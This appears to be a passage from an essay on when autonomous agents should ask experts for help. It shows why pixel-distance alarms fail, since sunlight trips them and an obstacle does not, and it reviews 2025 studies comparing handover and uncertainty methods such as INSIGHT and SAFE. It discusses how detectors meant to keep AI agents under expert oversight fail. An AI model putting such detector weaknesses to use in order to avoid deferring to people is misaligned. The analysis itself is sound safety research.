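Distance works well for numbers such as speed and position, but not for raw pixels. Suppose an obstacle covers 8 by 8 pixels and changes each pixel's three colour values by 25 levels. The new image is √(8 × 8 × 3 × 25²) = 346 away from the image of the empty road. If the sun comes out and all 12,288 values in the image rise by 5 levels, the distance is √(12,288 × 5²) = 554. An agent that asks for help when the distance exceeds 400 would ask when the sun comes out but not when the obstacle appears, and would drive into it.

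Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant stored case, not a complete description of what makes situations similar. But in this example, that distance is wrong. They acknowledge that their algorithm requires perfect distances, which is like requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector. A learned summary of the image would have fewer dimensions and might ignore the sunshine, but it might also ignore the obstacle, as the failures of autoencoders show.

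Distance-based alarms have only modest experimental support. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, across 19 environments. The agents trained without the expert on mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks, then faced new versions in which the expert could take over for a penalty. One family of methods measured how far an input lay from the centre of the training data in a learned space. Simpler scores based on the policy's confidence in its own action did significantly better than these in 10 of the 19 environments.

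No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking the expert at random, with a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Training the handover rule directly on the new tasks, with the expert present, substantially improved performance in 10 environments, but a rule for an unforeseen emergency can't be trained on that emergency in advance.

*INSIGHT* (2025) uses a vision-language-action model's uncertainty about each small piece of its output to decide when a robot should ask for help. The method was most reliable when trained on detailed labels of when the robot needed help. Like SAFE, it therefore depends on labelled examples of trouble, which don't exist for an unforeseen emergency.
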